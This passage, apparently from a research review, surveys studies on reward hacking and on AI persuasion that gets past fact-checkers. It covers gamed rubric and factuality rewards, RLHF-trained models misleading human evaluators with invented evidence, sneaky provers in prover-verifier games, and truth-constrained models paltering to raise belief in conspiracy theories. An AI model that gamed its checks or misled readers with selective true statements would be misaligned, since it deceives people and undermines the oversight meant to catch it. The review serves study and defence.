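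None of the five methods made the model substantially more factual on the common tests. Some rewards had other loopholes. One method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect this from answering:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Declining is therefore better whenever p is below 2/3. In four of the training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of the questions. The full published recipe avoided this during training, but the model that KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of the questions in a test of short factual answers, up from about 10% before training. The number of right answers fell from nine to two out of 500, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure ignores declined questions.

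Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted. VeriScore seldom accepted an unsupported statement, so its larger weakness was that it gave full credit to true statements whatever purpose they served. Staying silent would not help a persuader, but surrounding a misleading argument with accurate filler could.

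### A reward based on a list of criteria

For questions without a single right answer, developers often score responses with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria written for that question. A verifier checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how much a better verifier helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results but was not used in training.

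Before training, the weaker verifier, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

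With the weaker verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel found that most of what the model was learning to get credit for was not there. With the stronger verifier, the rate didn't rise during training, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science.

The stronger verifier agreed with the panel 92% of the time, yet around 20% of the credits it gave were wrong. It wrongly credited only about 5% of all criteria, but because responses failed most criteria, these mistakes made up a larger share of the credits.

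Using a larger model as the writer made little difference. When models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weaker verifier, the medical exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, are also consistent with exploitation. The model trained with the weaker verifier improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward was still rising.

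The verifiers made three kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, a criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something that the response left unstated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better model seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

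Mahmoud and colleagues also found that training can improve a model's results on a rubric while its responses are judged worse overall, a problem that a perfect verifier wouldn't solve. The panel of three models compared responses from the medical model trained with the stronger verifier with those from the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

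About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, probably because it's easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

The test probably exaggerates the reversal, because when judging without a rubric, the panel was told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubrics had encouraged. Judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

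A developer can at least detect when training has stopped helping. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the panel's scores improved, and was smallest within 100 training steps of their peak. The measurement requires access to the model during training, so a platform can't use it to check text from somebody else's model.

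### A reward for human approval

Before 2025, researchers had found that human judges have similar weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. Asking people to score every response would cost too much, so developers reward the model using scores from an automatic imitation of human judgment.

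The researchers trained small models from 2023 and 2024 to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward based on the general preferences of chatbot users and another based on people's judgments of similar answers. For the programs, a model earned the reward when its code passed two simple tests, because the human evaluators mostly relied on such tests. The researchers did not intend any of these rewards to encourage deception.

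People then judged whether the models' answers were correct. The table gives percentages before and after training. The first pair of columns covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All judgments in error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
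| Programs, simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase, since the evaluators had a financial incentive to be right, used all the time they were given for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

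The trained model defended wrong answers with selective quotations, more convincing invented evidence and less obvious causal fallacies. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. It had learned to satisfy a crude imitation of human checking, and what it learned also worked on real people.

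Evaluators had only three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, far too little time to read it properly. They would presumably have caught more errors with more time, although most readers probably spend less than three minutes checking a post. The rewards also seem to have contributed to the problem, because a model rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

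Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had accidentally learned to mislead.

### Training the checker as well

In all these experiments, the verifier stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it. In a *prover-verifier game*, researchers also train the verifier, using a model trained to convince it of wrong answers.

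*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for neural networks. In one example, a *verifier* must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. A *prover* always argues that it does, and sends the verifier the coordinates of a spot in the image. If there is a plus sign, the prover does best by pointing to it. If there isn't, the prover points to the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier learns to check that patch and answer no. The verifier can therefore get useful help from an untrustworthy prover.

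A good game should produce two properties. For a task such as solving mathematics problems, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define them as follows:

- *Completeness*: a helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same class wrote it.

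If the verifier rejects a correct solution, it raises a false alarm, and if it accepts an incorrect one, the prover has evaded it. Completeness rules out a verifier that rejects everything.

The verifier has to choose its rule first. Suppose instead that the prover commits to a way of arguing and the verifier adapts to it, when half of the possible claims are true. In the game that Anil and colleagues analyse, the prover's loss is −log q, where q is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover's messages are informative enough for the verifier to give 0.9 to true claims and 0.1 to false ones, the prover's average loss is:

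(−log 0.9 − log 0.1)/2 ≈ 1.20

If the prover's messages are useless, the verifier can only answer 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The prover therefore does better by making its messages useless. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

If the verifier first commits to a rule that only valid proofs can satisfy, the prover gains nothing by confusing it and does best by supplying valid proofs where they exist. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the problem. Otherwise it could adopt the rule "always answer yes" for a problem whose answer is yes, and learn nothing about checking. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier moves first in this way and a complete and sound rule exists, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the players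 have found such a rule.

This reverses Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, where the prosecutor gains by committing first to an investigation. A platform that deploys a fixed fact-checker also moves first, but to benefit, its designers would have to choose the checker's rule by anticipating how a persuader will respond. Most of the checkers in the earlier tests learned from ordinary claims that nobody had written to fool them.

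### Results in mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues tested the idea on grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers. They then trained a much larger prover to play two roles. The prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that did so when it played the sneaky role.

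The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, as newly trained sneaky provers generally needed more training to find a weakness. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the last of the five rounds. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

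Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions became harder for the contractors to judge.

The same training also made the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot. Its early solutions contained obvious mistakes, but later ones often had a single subtle flaw, and the contractors caught fewer of them. The drop in the contractors' detection rate comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, but it agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that training a model to fool an automatic judge can also make it better at fooling people.

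Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator has the right answer but argues for a wrong one.

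This system answered 56.9% of the problems correctly, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single prover trained in the older way answered 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They used small, older models and ran two rounds. Their sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

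### From mathematics to open argument

These games require problems with known answers. During training, the software compares the final answer with the known one to decide whether the verifier was right and which role earns its reward. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where known answers are difficult or expensive to collect. They suggest that training on many subjects with known answers might carry over to subjects without them, but they used only one mathematics dataset and didn't test this.

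An article arguing for a policy has no final answer to compare with an answer key. Researchers could use verdicts from human fact-checkers as the key, but these cover single claims that somebody has already investigated. They could also ask people whether they found an article misleading. But annotators often disagree about fallacies, and the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues became less accurate as the language model was trained to score well with a reward model that imitated their judgments. A verifier trained on such judgments would also learn the judges' mistakes.

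The definition of soundness would have to change too. In the mathematics games, a solution is incorrect if its final answer is wrong. For a paltering article, the answer key would need to label the impression the text gives as well as its sentences.

Texts with a known original are a promising middle case. Each of MontageLie's reordered stories comes with an accurate source, so researchers already know which version is misleading. They could reward one model for reordering true events in ways that escape detection, and train a verifier to catch the changes. The same should work for headlines, which a verifier can compare with the full article. But more training wouldn't help when only the persuader has access to the full record.

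Even in mathematics, nobody has shown that these verifiers are perfectly sound. The experiments could cover only a limited number of attacks, and a verifier that withstands 8,000 training steps might fail after 80,000.

### How reliable a trained evader would be

Training against a checker works, but none of these models came close to eliminating unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues' model, trained with the precision and relevance rewards, still made nearly 11 per response, half as many as before training. A fact-checker that flags each unsupported claim would still flag most of its long answers. A larger model with access to search would probably make far fewer unsupported claims.

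Success against one checker also doesn't guarantee success against another. Three stronger models unanimously rejected most of the new credits that Qwen had won from GPT-4o mini by the end of training. The padded answers that scored best on precision scored worst when GPT-4o was the judge. These particular tricks would be much less useful to an AI that had to pass several different checks at once, especially if it had trained against only one of them.

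Human readers are a weaker safeguard. Wen and colleagues trained models with an automatic reward, and people who had taken no part in the training still accepted 48% to 70% of the models' wrong answers.

None of the studies here rewarded a model for both changing readers' minds and passing automated checks, though a persuasive AI would need to do both. Cheng and You rewarded a model for changing another model's stance, with no penalty for falsehood. The factuality methods reward supported claims, whether or not they change anyone's mind. Wen and colleagues rewarded approval, which is closer to persuasion, but no fact-checker examined the claims.

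It's hard to predict how a model trained against a checker would behave, since learning to avoid flags might also weaken its arguments. But if the model loses reward for false claims and not for misleading selections of true ones, training would probably push it towards paltering, which existing checkers are worst at catching. A fair test would use checkers that weren't used in training. It would also have to measure what people believed after reading, since a persuasive text that leaves its readers better informed hasn't misled them.

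## Experiments on people: persuasion under a truth constraint and trust in unflagged content

A few experiments record both what people believe after talking with a persuasive AI and how an automated fact-checker rates the AI's claims. They help show whether an AI can change people's minds without making claims that a checker would flag.

### Persuasion when the model is free to lie

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Language models then tried to persuade them in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, and the participants rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

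A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, also from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive of eight sets of instructions told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. With this instruction, the number of checkable claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

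Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy, but by less. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that reply. With two open Llama models, this added 2.3 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate and no more persuasive.

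In a revised version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%.

An unconstrained persuader is easier to flag. The most persuasive combination would make about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, while the average one makes about one. If a fact-checker caught each inaccurate claim independently with a probability of one half, it would miss all of them in about half of the average conversations, but in only about 1% of the most persuasive ones.

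The inaccurate claims may not have contributed much to the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models seem to have persuaded people by supplying a lot of information, and to have made more mistakes as they supplied more.

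If so, a persuader could remove its false claims and remain almost as persuasive. But political positions usually have some true facts in their favour, and changing someone's opinion about a tax doesn't necessarily mislead them. A persuader arguing for something false may have fewer true facts to use.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined arguments for answers that were definitely right or wrong. People discussed reasoning questions with advisers, which were mostly language models. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Language models assigned to argue for the wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. Only 51 of all 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement without a false one, so advisers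 who were free to lie very rarely relied on paltering alone.

The misleading statements may still have made the models more persuasive. After adjusting for other tactics, the odds that a model persuaded someone who disagreed with it were 58% higher in conversations with misleading statements. This is only a correlation, and the coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.36, the lowest for any tactic).

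### Conspiracy theories with and without a truth constraint

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when a model must argue for a false conclusion with accurate claims. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. A language model then argued for or against the theory, chosen at random, in a conversation where participants sent four or five messages on average. Afterwards, they rated their belief again.

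In three of the studies, the model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. One participant, unsure whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, rated the theory at 49. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's rating rose to 99.

The remaining study added a truth constraint, which required GPT-4o to make accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade.

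To measure accuracy, software extracted the models' claims, kept those specific enough to check, and passed them to Sonar, a language model from the company Perplexity that searches the web. Sonar scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false. The table shows the results for models instructed to argue *for* the theories. The last column is the share of conversations in which the model tried to do so.

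| Model | Change in belief (points) | Claims rated false (%) | Model tried to persuade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | +4.6 | 5.9 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6 | 88 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6 | 21 |

When standard GPT-4o argued against the theories, it lowered belief by 12.9 points, about as much as it raised belief when it argued for them. On average, the truth had no significant advantage when the model could lie. Under the truth constraint, GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for one.

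The researchers didn't preregister this study separately, so they label its results exploratory. However, it repeated the preregistered procedure of the standard GPT-4o study and changed only the instructions, which they had settled before collecting any data.

### Refusals and weaker arguments

The constraint reduced the persuasive effect by about 7.3 points, partly because the model sometimes didn't argue for the theory. In 14.8% of the conversations it refused or ended up arguing the other side, often as it began to present accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. The average effect in the other 85.2% must therefore have been about:

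(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

Costello and colleagues' own comparison is consistent with this. When the constrained model did try to persuade, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's.

Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the 7.3 points lost and refusals for about 3, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to refusals. The split is approximate because the model didn't refuse at random. If it mostly refused to defend the theories with the least evidence, the ones it did defend were easier to support with true statements, and 4 points is an underestimate of how much the constraint weakened its arguments.

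A persuader could probably avoid the refusals by choosing or training a more obedient model, but that model would still have to find true statements that support a false conclusion. The 7.8 points are therefore a better guide than the 4.6 to what an obedient model of GPT-4o's ability could achieve.

### The most accurate conversations

Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations in each study with the highest average accuracy. In these, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as in its conversations overall. The version with its safeguards removed raised it by 10.7 points, and the constrained version by 5.1.

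These results suggest that the model didn't need many false claims to be persuasive, but the groups contain only 94 to 132 people each, and participants weren't assigned to more or less accurate conversations. Theories with some truth in them may have led to conversations that were both more accurate and more persuasive.

It is also unclear why the most accurate conversations with the standard model were about twice as persuasive as those with the constrained one. The two groups may not have been equally accurate, because each is the top quarter of a different study. The constraint may also have led the model to mention facts against the theory as well as facts for it.

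Costello and colleagues suggest that the constrained model was paltering by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side to imply something false. This is plausible, since most of the model's claims were accurate and most of the theories were false. They didn't test it by measuring what each conversation left out.

### Checking each claim and checking the conclusion

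An automated fact-checker produced the accuracy scores, so the study with the truth constraint is close to a direct test of whether an AI can pass such a checker and still mislead people. The checker rated 94.1% of the constrained model's claims as not false, but people's belief in mostly false theories still rose.

The model wouldn't have passed reliably, though. Each conversation contained about 12 claims that Sonar could check. If false claims were equally likely in every conversation, the share of conversations without any would be:

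(1 − 0.059)¹² ≈ 48%

The same calculation for standard GPT-4o gives about 4%. Both figures are probably too low, because false claims tend to cluster in particular conversations. But even under the constraint, a checker that flagged every claim scored below 40 might have flagged at least one in up to half of the conversations.

The researchers also had the checker rate the conspiracy theories themselves. It rated 91% of them false, 2% true, and the rest in between. A program that checked each conclusion as well as its supporting statements would therefore have flagged most of these conversations, however accurate the statements were. Checking conclusions is also much simpler than trying to detect how a text selects or arranges its facts.

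The check worked here because each participant had stated the conclusion before the conversation began, and because human fact-checkers have written about many of the theories for years. A persuader can leave the conclusion unstated, and software would then have to infer it first, as the half-truth detector TRACER does. It would also be harder to check a new theory, or an impression such as the idea that Rosa started the dispute with her landlord, because the web may contain nothing that settles the matter.

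GPT-4o was also not told to palter, that is, to mislead with true statements. Its instructions asked for logical accuracy as well as true facts, which arguably rules out paltering, and no one had trained it to palter or rewarded it for passing the checker. A model trained to palter and to pass the checker might be more persuasive than GPT-4o was under the truth constraint, and might make fewer false claims.

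These experiments used conversations, and an article would probably have a smaller effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved political opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation moved them by about 9. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Costello and colleagues measured belief on the same day, so we don't know how long the effect of truth-constrained persuasion lasts.

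### Differences between the 2026 models

In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, which were among the most capable models at the time, though their developers have since released newer ones. All four were allowed to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually followed their instructions, and raised belief more than standard GPT-4o had. The comparison is loose because the studies recruited people separately and the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation.

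GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points as a result. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but the other three results show that safety training doesn't always produce one.

Making more false claims didn't make the models more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief by 7 points less. Gemini also refused more often, which may explain part of the gap, but the result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

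Participants didn't seem to notice when a model was misleading them. In the study with the safeguards removed, those who heard arguments for a theory rated them as stronger and said they had learned more than those who heard arguments against one. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. Both groups rated the arguments they heard as about equally unbiased. One reason may be that the model arguing for a theory was agreeing with something participants already half believed.

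### Corrections and willingness to share

After participants rated their belief, the researchers told those who had heard arguments for a theory that the AI might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o then read the conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the study with the safeguards removed, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99 on the aircraft theory ended at 10.

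An AI-written fact-check can therefore undo the damage, at least when it comes immediately and everyone reads it. Those conditions rarely hold for ordinary misleading articles. The second model in these two studies also had many false statements to rebut. To correct an article with no false statements, it would have to find what the article left out, which current software does poorly.

People were also less willing to repeat what they had been persuaded of than one might expect. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After models argued against the theories, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of one fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude and Grok argued for the theories, the proportion rose by less than 9 points for each model, and neither increase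 was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people are more cautious when a post might embarrass them. Nobody published their posts, so the study measured only intentions.

### Paltering between people

Experiments with human speakers show what paltering can do when the speaker intends to mislead. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) had 80 students sell imaginary land in face-to-face negotiations. The land was worth up to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial use. Each buyer was secretly working for the researchers and planned to develop the land commercially.

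The sellers asked whether the buyer would use the land commercially. Depending on the condition, the buyer admitted it, lied that the land was for housing, or paltered. The paltering buyers began by saying truthfully that they had only ever developed residential property, and they avoided stating a plan. The table shows what sellers believed and the average lowest price they would accept.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the use was commercial (%) | Lowest acceptable price ($ million) |
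|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92 | 53.6 |
| Paltering | 8 | 46.5 |
| Lie | 3 | 45.2 |

Paltering lowered the price 85% as much as lying did. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 80 sellers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

Relative to lying, paltering was therefore more effective in this negotiation than truth-constrained argument was in Costello and colleagues' study. The buyers had chosen a true statement in advance for a question they knew was coming, and the sellers had no other information about the buyers' plans. GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate and had to improvise arguments about theories that most participants had probably heard people dispute. The negotiation suggests that a persuader limited to true statements can be almost as effective as one that lies, if it controls what the other person knows.

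The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the buyer's real plan. They then rated honesty at 6.0 out of 7 for the honest buyers, 3.0 for the paltering buyers and 2.3 for the lying buyers. The difference between paltering and lying was again not significant. A palterer who expects to deal with the same people again therefore risks much the same damage to their reputation as a liar, but an anonymous account that publishes misleading articles has little reputation to lose.

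Questions about data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino, led her co-authors to publish who had collected the data for their joint work. According to Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, three of the four say she helped collect data only for a survey of executives, which isn't used here, and the fourth didn't know.

### How readers treat content without a flag

Software that flags some texts can also change how readers judge the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (*The Implied Truth Effect*, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people judge the headlines without warnings as more accurate. Participants seem to have assumed that someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong. According to MIT News, the two online experiments showed 6,739 US residents true and false headlines laid out as they would be on Facebook.

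The inference is reasonable if the checker looks at everything. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and a checker flags 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Out of 100 headlines, 20 false ones and 47.5 true ones remain unflagged, so the probability that an unflagged headline is true is:

47.5 / (47.5 + 20) ≈ 70%

If the same checker examines only one headline in ten, the probability is about 51%, so a missing flag is almost no evidence that a headline is true. Readers rarely know what share of headlines a checker examines.

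A missing flag is even weaker evidence that an article is free of paltering, because claim-level checkers seldom catch it. Readers trust the misleading article because it is unflagged, although it was never tested for paltering. A better checker of individual statements could make this worse by giving readers more reason to trust whatever it doesn't flag.

In the headline experiments, adding a "Verified" label to true stories removed the effect, because readers could then tell which stories someone had checked. The label could backfire with paltering, because a program that awards it whenever the evidence supports every statement would also give it to the misleading article.

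Flags can also make readers too suspicious. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, reviews earlier experiments in which measures against misinformation made people doubt authentic information. In one, maliciously attached labels lowered the credibility of authentic content. Saboteurs could therefore discourage people from believing an accurate report by getting it flagged.

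Readers seem to take automated warnings at least as seriously as others. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to AI, human fact-checkers, a platform or other users with no warning. All of them lowered trust in false information, and AI warnings were slightly more effective overall. The effect of AI warnings also depended less on people's prior trust in news organisations than that of the other warnings. This is an advantage when the software is right, but readers may also accept its mistakes.

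### Trust after a clean record

A persuader could also benefit from going unflagged for a long time before it misleads anyone. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for either the right answer on all of the first four questions or the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth question, where participants started out confident of the right answer, it always argued for a wrong one.

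When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those whose assistant had previously been right accepted its wrong answer, compared with 21% of those whose assistant had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference.

Automated flags could provide some of the missing feedback. But if they catch only false statements, they wouldn't warn users about an assistant that misleads with true ones. An absence of flags may mainly keep trust from falling rather than raise it, because people relied heavily on the assistants from the first conversation. In a later experiment with GPT-5, when the assistant had been right in every conversation between the first and the last, success rose only from 83% to 90%, and the increase wasn't significant.

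### Flags that name a manipulative tactic

Most experiments on warnings concern false statements. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested flags on manipulative tactics such as flattery and false urgency, which are closer to what a fallacy detector would report. The 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose, such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, for instance steering them towards high-risk decisions.

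About half of the participants saw flags. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open an explanation that highlighted the manipulative words and described the chatbot's possible motive.

Belief moved towards the chatbot's aim by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without flags and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. People who saw flags also rated the advice as more biased and were less inclined to follow it. They rarely confronted the chatbot, and questioned its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages.

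The experiment doesn't show how much the individual flags contributed, since everyone who saw them also saw the general notice, which might have produced much of the effect by itself. The study also had no honest chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much false alarms would discourage people from taking good advice.

The flags were also more accurate than a real detector's could be, because the interface took them from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating which tactic it would use. The researchers had first tried a language model that read only the replies, but on 100 replies its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

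## What is observed on platforms

Experiments can measure how often a reworded claim gets past a checker, or how much a misleading conversation changes participants' beliefs. Platform records add how many people saw a story and whether anyone flagged it. But they rarely show what the person who posted it intended, and they can't identify misleading posts that nobody recognised as misleading, so a count of the falsehoods on a platform includes only the ones somebody caught.

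### Vaccine stories on Facebook

When the United States began vaccinating people against COVID-19, professional fact-checkers flagged false posts on Facebook. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand later estimated how much the flagged links had reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated, and how much unflagged links had. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release about their paper in Science, explains that they combined persuasion with exposure. In outline:

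impact per user = sum over all links of (effect of one view × number of views) ÷ number of users

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. A single debunked item lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 1.5 percentage points. In the second, 10,122 Americans responded to 90 widely shared articles, and a separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Once the researchers accounted for that, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

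The researchers then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Flagged links received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, the researchers estimated that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 points per US user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

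A rough calculation shows why the gap is so large. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so 8.7 million views come to 0.037 per user:

0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 points

That is close to the published 0.05. The remaining views average about 11.5 per user, so an average loss of 0.2 points per view would be enough to produce the other figure. Unflagged links could be much less persuasive than flagged ones and still do more harm in total.

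The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which added that a federal health agency was investigating. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never read past a headline. The headline suggests that the vaccine caused the death because it came first, as in the example of the mushroom eaten before a bout of nausea. A checker that examines each statement would find nothing to refute.

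### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The factor of 46 is an estimate from a model with several uncertain inputs. The researchers tested 130 headlines and predicted the effects of the rest. They measured what people intended to do just after reading one headline and weighted that effect by the number of views. If a tenth alarming headline changes someone's mind less than the first did, this method exaggerates the harm from unflagged links more than the harm from flagged ones, because people saw unflagged links far more often.

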